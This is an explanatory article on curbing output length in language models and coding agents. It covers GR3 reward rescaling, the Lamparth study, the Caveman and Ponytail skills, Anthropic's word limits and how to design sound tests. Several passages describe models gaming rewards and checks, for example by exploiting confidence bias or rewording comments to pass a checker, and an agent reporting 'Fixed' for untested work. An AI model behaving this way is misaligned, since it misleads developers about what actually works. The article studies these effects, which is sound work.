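In reinforcement learning, a developer can add a length term to the reward even if a test suite supplies the rest. GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), which Li and colleagues propose in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, adjusts the reward of each answer in a GRPO group as follows:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the original reward, ℓ is the length of the answer and ℓ̄ is the average length in the group of answers the model gave to the same prompt. A hard problem with long answers therefore gets a larger length allowance.

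This table compares GR3 with a subtracted penalty of 0.25 × ℓ/ℓ̄, for a group whose answers average 1,000 tokens. GR3's α is 0.33, the value Li and colleagues used for math and code:

| Answer | Original reward | After subtraction | After GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.875 | 0.858 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 1 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |

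Both methods favour the shorter correct answer, but subtracting a length penalty also gives a shorter wrong answer a higher reward than a longer one. If the model can't solve a problem, the easiest way to raise its reward is to give up quickly. Under GR3, wrong answers get zero at any length, so brevity raises the reward only when an answer is at least partly successful. When Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty, length fell rapidly and task reward declined at every penalty strength they tried.

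Applying a subtracted penalty only to correct answers has the same effect as GR3 when the reward is 0 or 1. A reward model also gives scores in between, so this method needs a cutoff for which answers are good enough to penalise, and that creates a jump at the cutoff. In the RLHF experiments, every cutoff tested led to lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and to answers shorter than the original model's. GR3 needs no cutoff, but its rewards can't be negative. It divides the reward by a number that grows with length, which would bring a negative reward closer to zero and favour long answers. Li and colleagues therefore first convert the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

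They trained Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode on prompts from Arena's users and tested it on two chat benchmarks:

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

Training with ordinary GRPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 13.4 points and doubled the length of the answers. GR3 raised the score by 15.6 points with almost no change in length, so the extra text wasn't necessary for the higher score. The scores have no length correction, so a judge biased towards long answers would have helped GRPO, which makes GR3's result more convincing. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GR3 matched GRPO's score, but the answers from the GR3-trained model still grew by 21%.

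For chat, α was only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. Such a small penalty can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which magnifies small differences when the answers have similar scores.

How a method measures length can also affect accuracy. A penalty that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025 takes the difference between each answer's length and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. On easy problems, all the answers may have nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens bring a heavy penalty. After 800 training steps, a model trained with the stronger version of this penalty scored 60.5% on MATH500, a set of math problems, against 87.2% for ordinary GRPO and 88.7% for GR3. In one example, the model reduced its working to a single incoherent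 line and got the answer wrong.

GR3 would favour the two-line pagination fix over the nine-line one only if at least one other attempt in the group failed. Li and colleagues exclude groups in which every answer gets full marks, because a correct answer that is longer than average may look like a bad one. An easy bug that the model fixes every time would therefore not train it to write less.

### What a length penalty can change besides length

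Rewards for different features can interact. In the earlier calculation for RLHF, a reward of b per token raised the mean length by (b/β) × σ², where σ² is the variance of length. Under similar assumptions, the same reward shifts the mean of any other feature by

(b/β) × covariance(length, feature)

where the covariance describes the answers of the starting model. Removing the length reward undoes that shift. If the longer answers were usually better, quality falls. If they were usually more cautious, with phrases such as "I'm not certain", confidence rises.

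Lamparth and colleagues use a calculation of this kind to prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction worked. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model, and the correction improves true quality in two of them but reduces it in the other two. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for when the policy shifts toward another unwanted feature and quality doesn't improve.

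To look for this in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran four training runs for each value of λ:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
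| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty, not RLHF itself, caused the decline. Fifteen points of accuracy is a lot to lose for answers that were 17% shorter. After a similar shift, a coding agent might say "Fixed" instead of "This should work, but I couldn't run the invoice tests."

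The cause of the lost accuracy is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, and that the model learned to exploit this once longer answers no longer earned more reward. The penalty may also have overcorrected, removing text that helped the model reach the right answer. Both could have happened. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and a penalty subtracted from the reward. GR3's chat experiments used the same reward model, but their benchmark scores don't show whether confidence or factual accuracy changed.

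Correcting for length doesn't necessarily change other features that correlate with it. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. It might have been expected to make the model more flattering, because in 14,375 answers from eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter.

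The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting. In five of them, including Park and colleagues' DPO penalty and ALBM, quality fell in at least one setting. The other corrections may still have worked. Even the fuller tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend can only rule out shifts towards the features they measure.

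### Tests on code

Kim and colleagues tested their methods mainly on general chat, as did Zhao and colleagues. Bu and colleagues also tested their WebGPT-trained reward models on Stack Exchange answers to technical questions, the data closest to coding help. The ordinary reward model was right 60.7% of the time, the adaptive correction (ALBM) 59.1%, and the two uniform corrections about 54%. ALBM avoided most of the accuracy loss seen with the uniform corrections but was still no better than leaving the bias in place.

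GR3 is the only one of these methods with results for generated programs. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, and measured two code benchmarks:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | LiveCodeBench score | Mean tokens | MultiPL-E score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 11,496 | 69.7 | 4,121 |
| GRPO | 42.4 | 10,956 | 71.1 | 4,794 |
| GR3 | 41.6 | 7,504 | 70.9 | 2,127 |

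Training with GR3 instead of GRPO reduced token use by 32% on LiveCodeBench and 56% on MultiPL-E, and lowered scores by less than a point. But the token counts include both the reasoning and the final program, and most of the reduction probably came from the reasoning. None of the tests of these training methods counted comments or evaluated the summaries that agents write.

A penalty on total length only weakly rewards dropping comments. If an average answer has 10,000 tokens and 200 of them are comments, deleting all the comments raises GR3's adjusted reward by 0.5%, while cutting 2,000 tokens of reasoning raises it by 5%. To reduce comments, a developer could apply the penalty to comment tokens alone, but the model might then move the same explanations into its chat messages or longer variable names. Measuring each kind of text separately, before and after training, would show whether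 this had happened.

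## Shortening output with instructions and settings, and testing the result

Most developers can't retrain the model behind their coding assistant, but they can change the assistant's instructions and settings, as can the company that makes it. These changes take effect immediately, though each affects only some of the text that the assistant produces.

### What each control changes

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* divides the agent's output into reasoning, tool calls, and text for the user, such as plans, progress updates and the closing summary. New code and its comments are part of the tool calls because the agent sends them to the tool that edits the file, so a setting that shortens text for the user can leave every redundant comment in place.

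| Control | Output it changes |
|---|---|
| Rule in a system prompt or project instruction file | Whatever the rule names |
| OpenAI's verbosity setting | Replies |
| OpenAI's reasoning effort | Reasoning |
| Anthropic's effort | Reasoning, tool calls and text |
| Hiding progress messages | What the developer sees |
| Automatic comment check | Comments in files |

Developers can add their own rules in a project instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`. For the pagination fix, a rule might be "End with one sentence on the cause, and mention anything you couldn't test." The model can still ignore a rule or apply it badly.

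OpenAI's verbosity setting has three levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes low as minimal prose, medium as the default, and high as suited to audits, teaching or handing work to someone else. OpenAI calls the setting a hint and recommends changing it instead of rewriting the prompt. The code change *feat(gpt5): add model_verbosity for GPT‑5 via Responses API (#2108)* added the setting to Codex, at first only for GPT-5 models.

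OpenAI and Anthropic also both have an effort setting, but the two settings cover different output. OpenAI's has seven levels, from none to max, and lower ones can reduce the tokens spent on reasoning, according to its reference. Anthropic's affects every token in the response and works even with reasoning switched off, according to its documentation. Anthropic explains in a tutorial that the model also makes fewer checks at lower effort. In the long version of the pagination fix, lower effort might remove both the message "Let me double-check that everything looks right" and the check itself.

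Hiding messages that the model has already written saves the developer reading time but no tokens. It also makes a wrong plan harder to notice early. Codex lets users turn off the summaries of its reasoning, which removes text from the screen but doesn't stop the reasoning.

An automatic comment check is a program that inspects the agent's changes before they enter the project. A simple one could flag any comment that shares at least half its words with the line below. It would catch `# Import the math module` above `import math` but miss `# Get the number of items` above `item_count = len(items)`, where only "items" matches. A stricter check would catch more redundant comments but would also flag some useful ones.

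The agent may then learn to satisfy the check without improving the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* tested a related method, in which a program checks the code for quality problems and sends its warnings back to the model. This reduced the number of warnings, but an LLM judge rated the resulting code lower with every model tested. An agent could similarly pass a comment check by rewording the comment.

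### Caveman and Ponytail

Two popular add-ons, or skills, instruct coding agents to write less. Caveman makes an agent talk in clipped phrases while leaving code and commands unchanged. According to IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans*, its creator, Julius Brussee, told reporters that much of his spending on Claude Code went to pleasantries, hedging and transitions. Ponytail aims to reduce surplus code by telling the agent to check whether the code is needed and whether the project, the standard library or the platform already provides it, and then to write the minimum that works.

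JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, tested both with Claude Code on tasks that their creators hadn't chosen:

| Add-on and measure | Creator's claim | JetBrains' result |
|---|---|---|
| Caveman, output tokens | −65% | −8.5% |
| Ponytail, code written | −54% | −15.4% |
| Ponytail, cost | −20% | −10.3% |
| Ponytail, time | −27% | −11% |

JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) attributes the first gap to how little of an agent's output is narration; most is code and tool calls. If Caveman shortened prose by 65% and changed nothing else, an overall saving of 8.5% would mean that prose was only about 13% of the tokens, so removing all of it would save no more than that. Across 82 tasks, the agent scored higher with Caveman on eight, lower on ten and the same on the rest.

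The claimed reduction in code in Ponytail's first benchmark was 80% to 94%, but the comparison was with a model answering in chat, which often offered several alternative solutions. Scott Logic (2026), a software consultancy, repeated the test with a small Claude model. The average answer had 108 lines of code without Ponytail and 8.25 with it. Replacing Ponytail with one sentence asking for one example and no commentary gave an average of 16 lines. Adding "Follow YAGNI principles, and one-liner solutions" lowered the average to 6.9, fewer than with Ponytail. YAGNI ("You Ain't Gonna Need It") is an old programming maxim against building features before anyone needs them.

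Ponytail's creator responded by rebuilding the benchmark to test Claude Code on 12 features for a real web application, which produced the 54% figure. According to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge* (2026), the project now says the earlier figure was the best result on a single task, misreported as an average. The project also reports that a plain instruction to write one-liners removed a safety check that Ponytail kept.

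The results behind the average vary widely between tasks. *Ponytail для Claude Code, Codex и Cursor*, a Russian guide on electrikman.ru, repeats the project's figures, in which a date picker shrank from 404 lines to 23 by using the browser's built-in one, while a search feature stayed at 44. The guide also notes that Ponytail raised costs for two OpenAI models in its creator's own test.

In JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* (2026), the skill reduced code by 31% on larger programs and had almost no effect where the agent already wrote little. JetBrains chose this split after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. The overall reduction in code could also be due to chance (p = 0.088), but the evidence for lower cost was stronger (p = 0.004).

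When JetBrains made Ponytail available and let the model decide when to use it, the model didn't use it in any of ten sessions. The results in the table come from runs where JetBrains put the instructions in the prompt. Even then, the model followed them unevenly. The instructions call for a comment marking each deliberate shortcut, but the model wrote one only once in 80 tasks.

### The word limits in Claude Code

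In April 2026, Anthropic found that an instruction to write less may have made its coding agent worse. The company was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be more verbose than the previous model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. The company tried to reduce it through training, prompting, and changes to how the product displays reasoning.

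An instruction added to Claude Code's system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words. It also limited final responses to 100 words, unless a task required more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

By then, Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code for over a month. As part of this, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20, four days after introducing them.

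The limits can't explain most of the complaints, because two earlier changes also caused problems. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on April 7. A separate bug, introduced on March 26 and fixed on April 10, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

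Anthropic left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the effect of the word limits:

- It didn't name the evaluation or give its size, the number of runs or a margin of error.
- It didn't say whether 3% meant percentage points or a relative change. A 3% drop from a score of 60% could leave 57% or 58.2%.
- It listed Sonnet 4.6 as affected too, but gave no result for it.
- It didn't report how much text the limits saved, or which of the two did the harm.

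It also said that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It did not identify those changes, so the case is weak evidence that brevity alone makes an agent worse at coding.

The more evaluations Anthropic ran, the more likely it is that at least one dropped by chance. If it had run 20 unrelated evaluations, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a misleading drop when the limits had no effect, the chance of at least one such drop would be about 40%. A drop on the same evaluation for two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

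If the loss was real, the 25-word limit may have kept the model from working through problems in its messages between actions. Those messages stay in the conversation, so the model can refer to them later. Some of the models that Pan and colleagues tested solved fewer problems when they couldn't write comments, perhaps for a similar reason. But Anthropic didn't report a cause, and the limits didn't apply to the model's separate reasoning.

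Word limits are also a poor way to find padding. The long version of the pagination fix stays within both limits, with a closing summary of 85 words and three progress notes of at most 13 words each. On a difficult task, the same limits could make an agent leave out something the developer needs.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model, along with further ablations, for every change to the system prompt. It gives changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and releases them gradually. It also restricts instructions written for one model to that model.

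An instruction that suits one model may not suit the next. Anthropic later cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for a newer class of models, which it found worked better with fewer instructions and examples, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Default effort also varies by model. Most default to high in Anthropic's current documentation, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

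### Prompts against surplus code

Anthropic's limits applied to messages, while Orlanski and colleagues tested instructions about code on SlopCodeBench, where an agent repeatedly extends its own program. Using three OpenAI models, they compared a basic prompt that asked only for a working solution with two alternatives. The "anti-slop" prompt listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and the "plan-first" prompt required a written plan before any code.

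These are the results for the anti-slop prompt, with the basic prompt's figure first in each cell. Verbosity is the share of wasteful or duplicated lines, and erosion is the share of complexity in a few complicated functions:

| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
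| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompts lowered initial verbosity by up to 34.8%, but the code then deteriorated about as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Quality improved from start to finish only for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt.

A lower starting point is still worth having. If verbosity rises by 0.013 at each checkpoint, a program that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.39 after seven more checkpoints, while one that starts at 0.20 reaches 0.29, which is still below where the first began. But a project that keeps growing will eventually need someone to clean up the code. Since most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, asking the agent to merge repeated code at each checkpoint might help more than another list of patterns to avoid.

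Some of the improvement may come from how verbosity is scored. If the anti-slop prompt lists patterns that the scoring rules also check for, an agent can lower its score by replacing those patterns with others that are just as wasteful. Erosion isn't measured with such rules, though, and it fell even more.

The two prompts produced cleaner code, but the cost per checkpoint rose by an average of 12.1%. The published costs imply an increase of about 16% for the anti-slop prompt and 8% for the plan-first prompt. Orlanski and colleagues also report that correctness fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

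That drop is uncertain. Most of the drop with the anti-slop prompt came from GPT-5.5, which passed about 18 of the 196 checkpoints instead of 29, while GPT-5.3 Codex showed no drop. Checkpoints in the same problem aren't independent, because one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. The figures for the basic prompt also match each model's best run, which Orlanski and colleagues selected mainly by how many checkpoints it solved. Unless they selected the runs for the other prompts the same way, the comparison makes the loss look larger than it is.

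The review *Beyond Passing Tests* compared ten prompting methods on one leading commercial model and three open ones, giving each method the same number of model calls. Studies of prompts often lack this control, and without it, methods that call the model several times may look better only because they get more attempts.

With a single call, prompts asking for higher-quality code increased the number of problems that automatic checks found but hardly changed the code's complexity or its ratings from LLM judges. The review's measures cover quality in general, so these results don't contradict the lower verbosity on SlopCodeBench. The number of problems may have increased because a model asked for quality adds more documentation and error handling, which gives the checks more code to flag.

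The review compared quality prompts with best-of-n sampling at four, eight and 16 calls, using a ranking based largely on automatic checks to choose the best answer. Best-of-n did at least as well in most comparisons, even on measures that the ranking didn't use. A developer who can make several calls may therefore do better to generate several ordinary patches and choose among them than to keep refining one prompt. To favor shorter patches, the ranking would need to count surplus code and comments.

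### Designing a sound test

A test of an instruction to write less should run the agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction and keep everything else the same, including the model, software version and effort setting. The tester should also confirm that the model received the instruction in one condition and not in the other. JetBrains checked every run for this because Ponytail's creator had discovered that an earlier version of the project's benchmark was applying Ponytail in both conditions.

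Reasoning, messages between tool calls, the final response, comments, executable code and any extra documents should each be counted separately. Even a simple count of lines can mislead. In seven of JetBrains' tasks, the agent with Ponytail wrote between 51 and 230 lines of code, while the ordinary agent appeared to write none. The ordinary agent had run its code without saving it to a file, and JetBrains counted only saved code. The mistake had little effect on the overall result, but in the group of tasks with the least code, it made Ponytail appear to raise the total from 104 lines to 910.

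Tests that the agent can't see should measure whether its code works, and people should judge whether its messages are useful. Giving these people a practical task would reveal more than having them rate the messages on a scale from too terse to too verbose. For example, developers could read either the short or the long report on a change and then say what the agent had left untested. The tester would record how many answered correctly and how long they took. Each developer should see only one report on a given change, since the first would give away the answer.

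Ablations can show which rule caused a change, but rules may interact. Suppose that an agent solves these shares of its tasks under four invented prompts:

| | Without the word limits | With the word limits |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 60% |
| Old prompt with other changes | 60% | 57% |

Adding the limits to the old prompt would suggest that they are harmless, but removing them from the final prompt would reveal the three-point loss. Something similar could have happened at Anthropic, which blamed a combination of changes. When two rules might interact, it is safest to test the prompt with neither rule, with each rule alone, and with both. The same applies to the 25-word and 100-word limits, which Anthropic introduced together.

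### How many tasks the test needs

A loss of three points is hard to detect. Suppose that an agent solves 60% of tasks without an instruction and 57% with it. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If each version attempts a different set of tasks, the number needed in each group is approximately

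n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The products in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the difference to detect.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number because tasks that both solve, or both fail, no longer add noise. Only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If those are 10% of the total, a three-point loss means that 6.5% of tasks succeed only without the instruction and 3.5% only with it. The number of tasks is then approximately

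n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

That is 1,740 runs in total, compared with about 8,400 for separate groups.

The 10% figure may be too low. In JetBrains' tests, scores differed on 22% of tasks for Caveman and 19% for Ponytail, although those scores included partial credit. If outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, the number of tasks needed doubles to about 1,740. At that rate, an 80-task test could reliably detect only losses of about 14 points or more, which is why JetBrains doesn't claim that Ponytail leaves quality unchanged.

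Small tests can also suggest large effects that later disappear. In JetBrains' first ten tasks, Caveman appeared to save 29.5% of output tokens. In a ten-task trial of Ponytail, the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and the cost rose by 9.6%, but neither change appeared in the full test. Running each task several times helps average out luck, but it doesn't replace testing more tasks, because an instruction may help or harm some kinds of task more than others.

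Detecting a large saving in tokens usually takes fewer tasks than detecting a small loss of correctness. A test with enough tasks to show that an instruction saves tokens can therefore have too few to show that it breaks some programs.

A test that finds no loss hasn't necessarily ruled one out. To rule one out, a tester should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then keep testing until the margin of error excludes anything larger. If there is really no loss and outcomes differ on 10% of tasks, ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point with the same power takes about 7,800 paired tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500. A company could collect that many results by releasing a change gradually and comparing real sessions with and without it. But real sessions rarely come with hidden tests, so the company would need other signs of failure, such as how often developers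 undo the agent's work.
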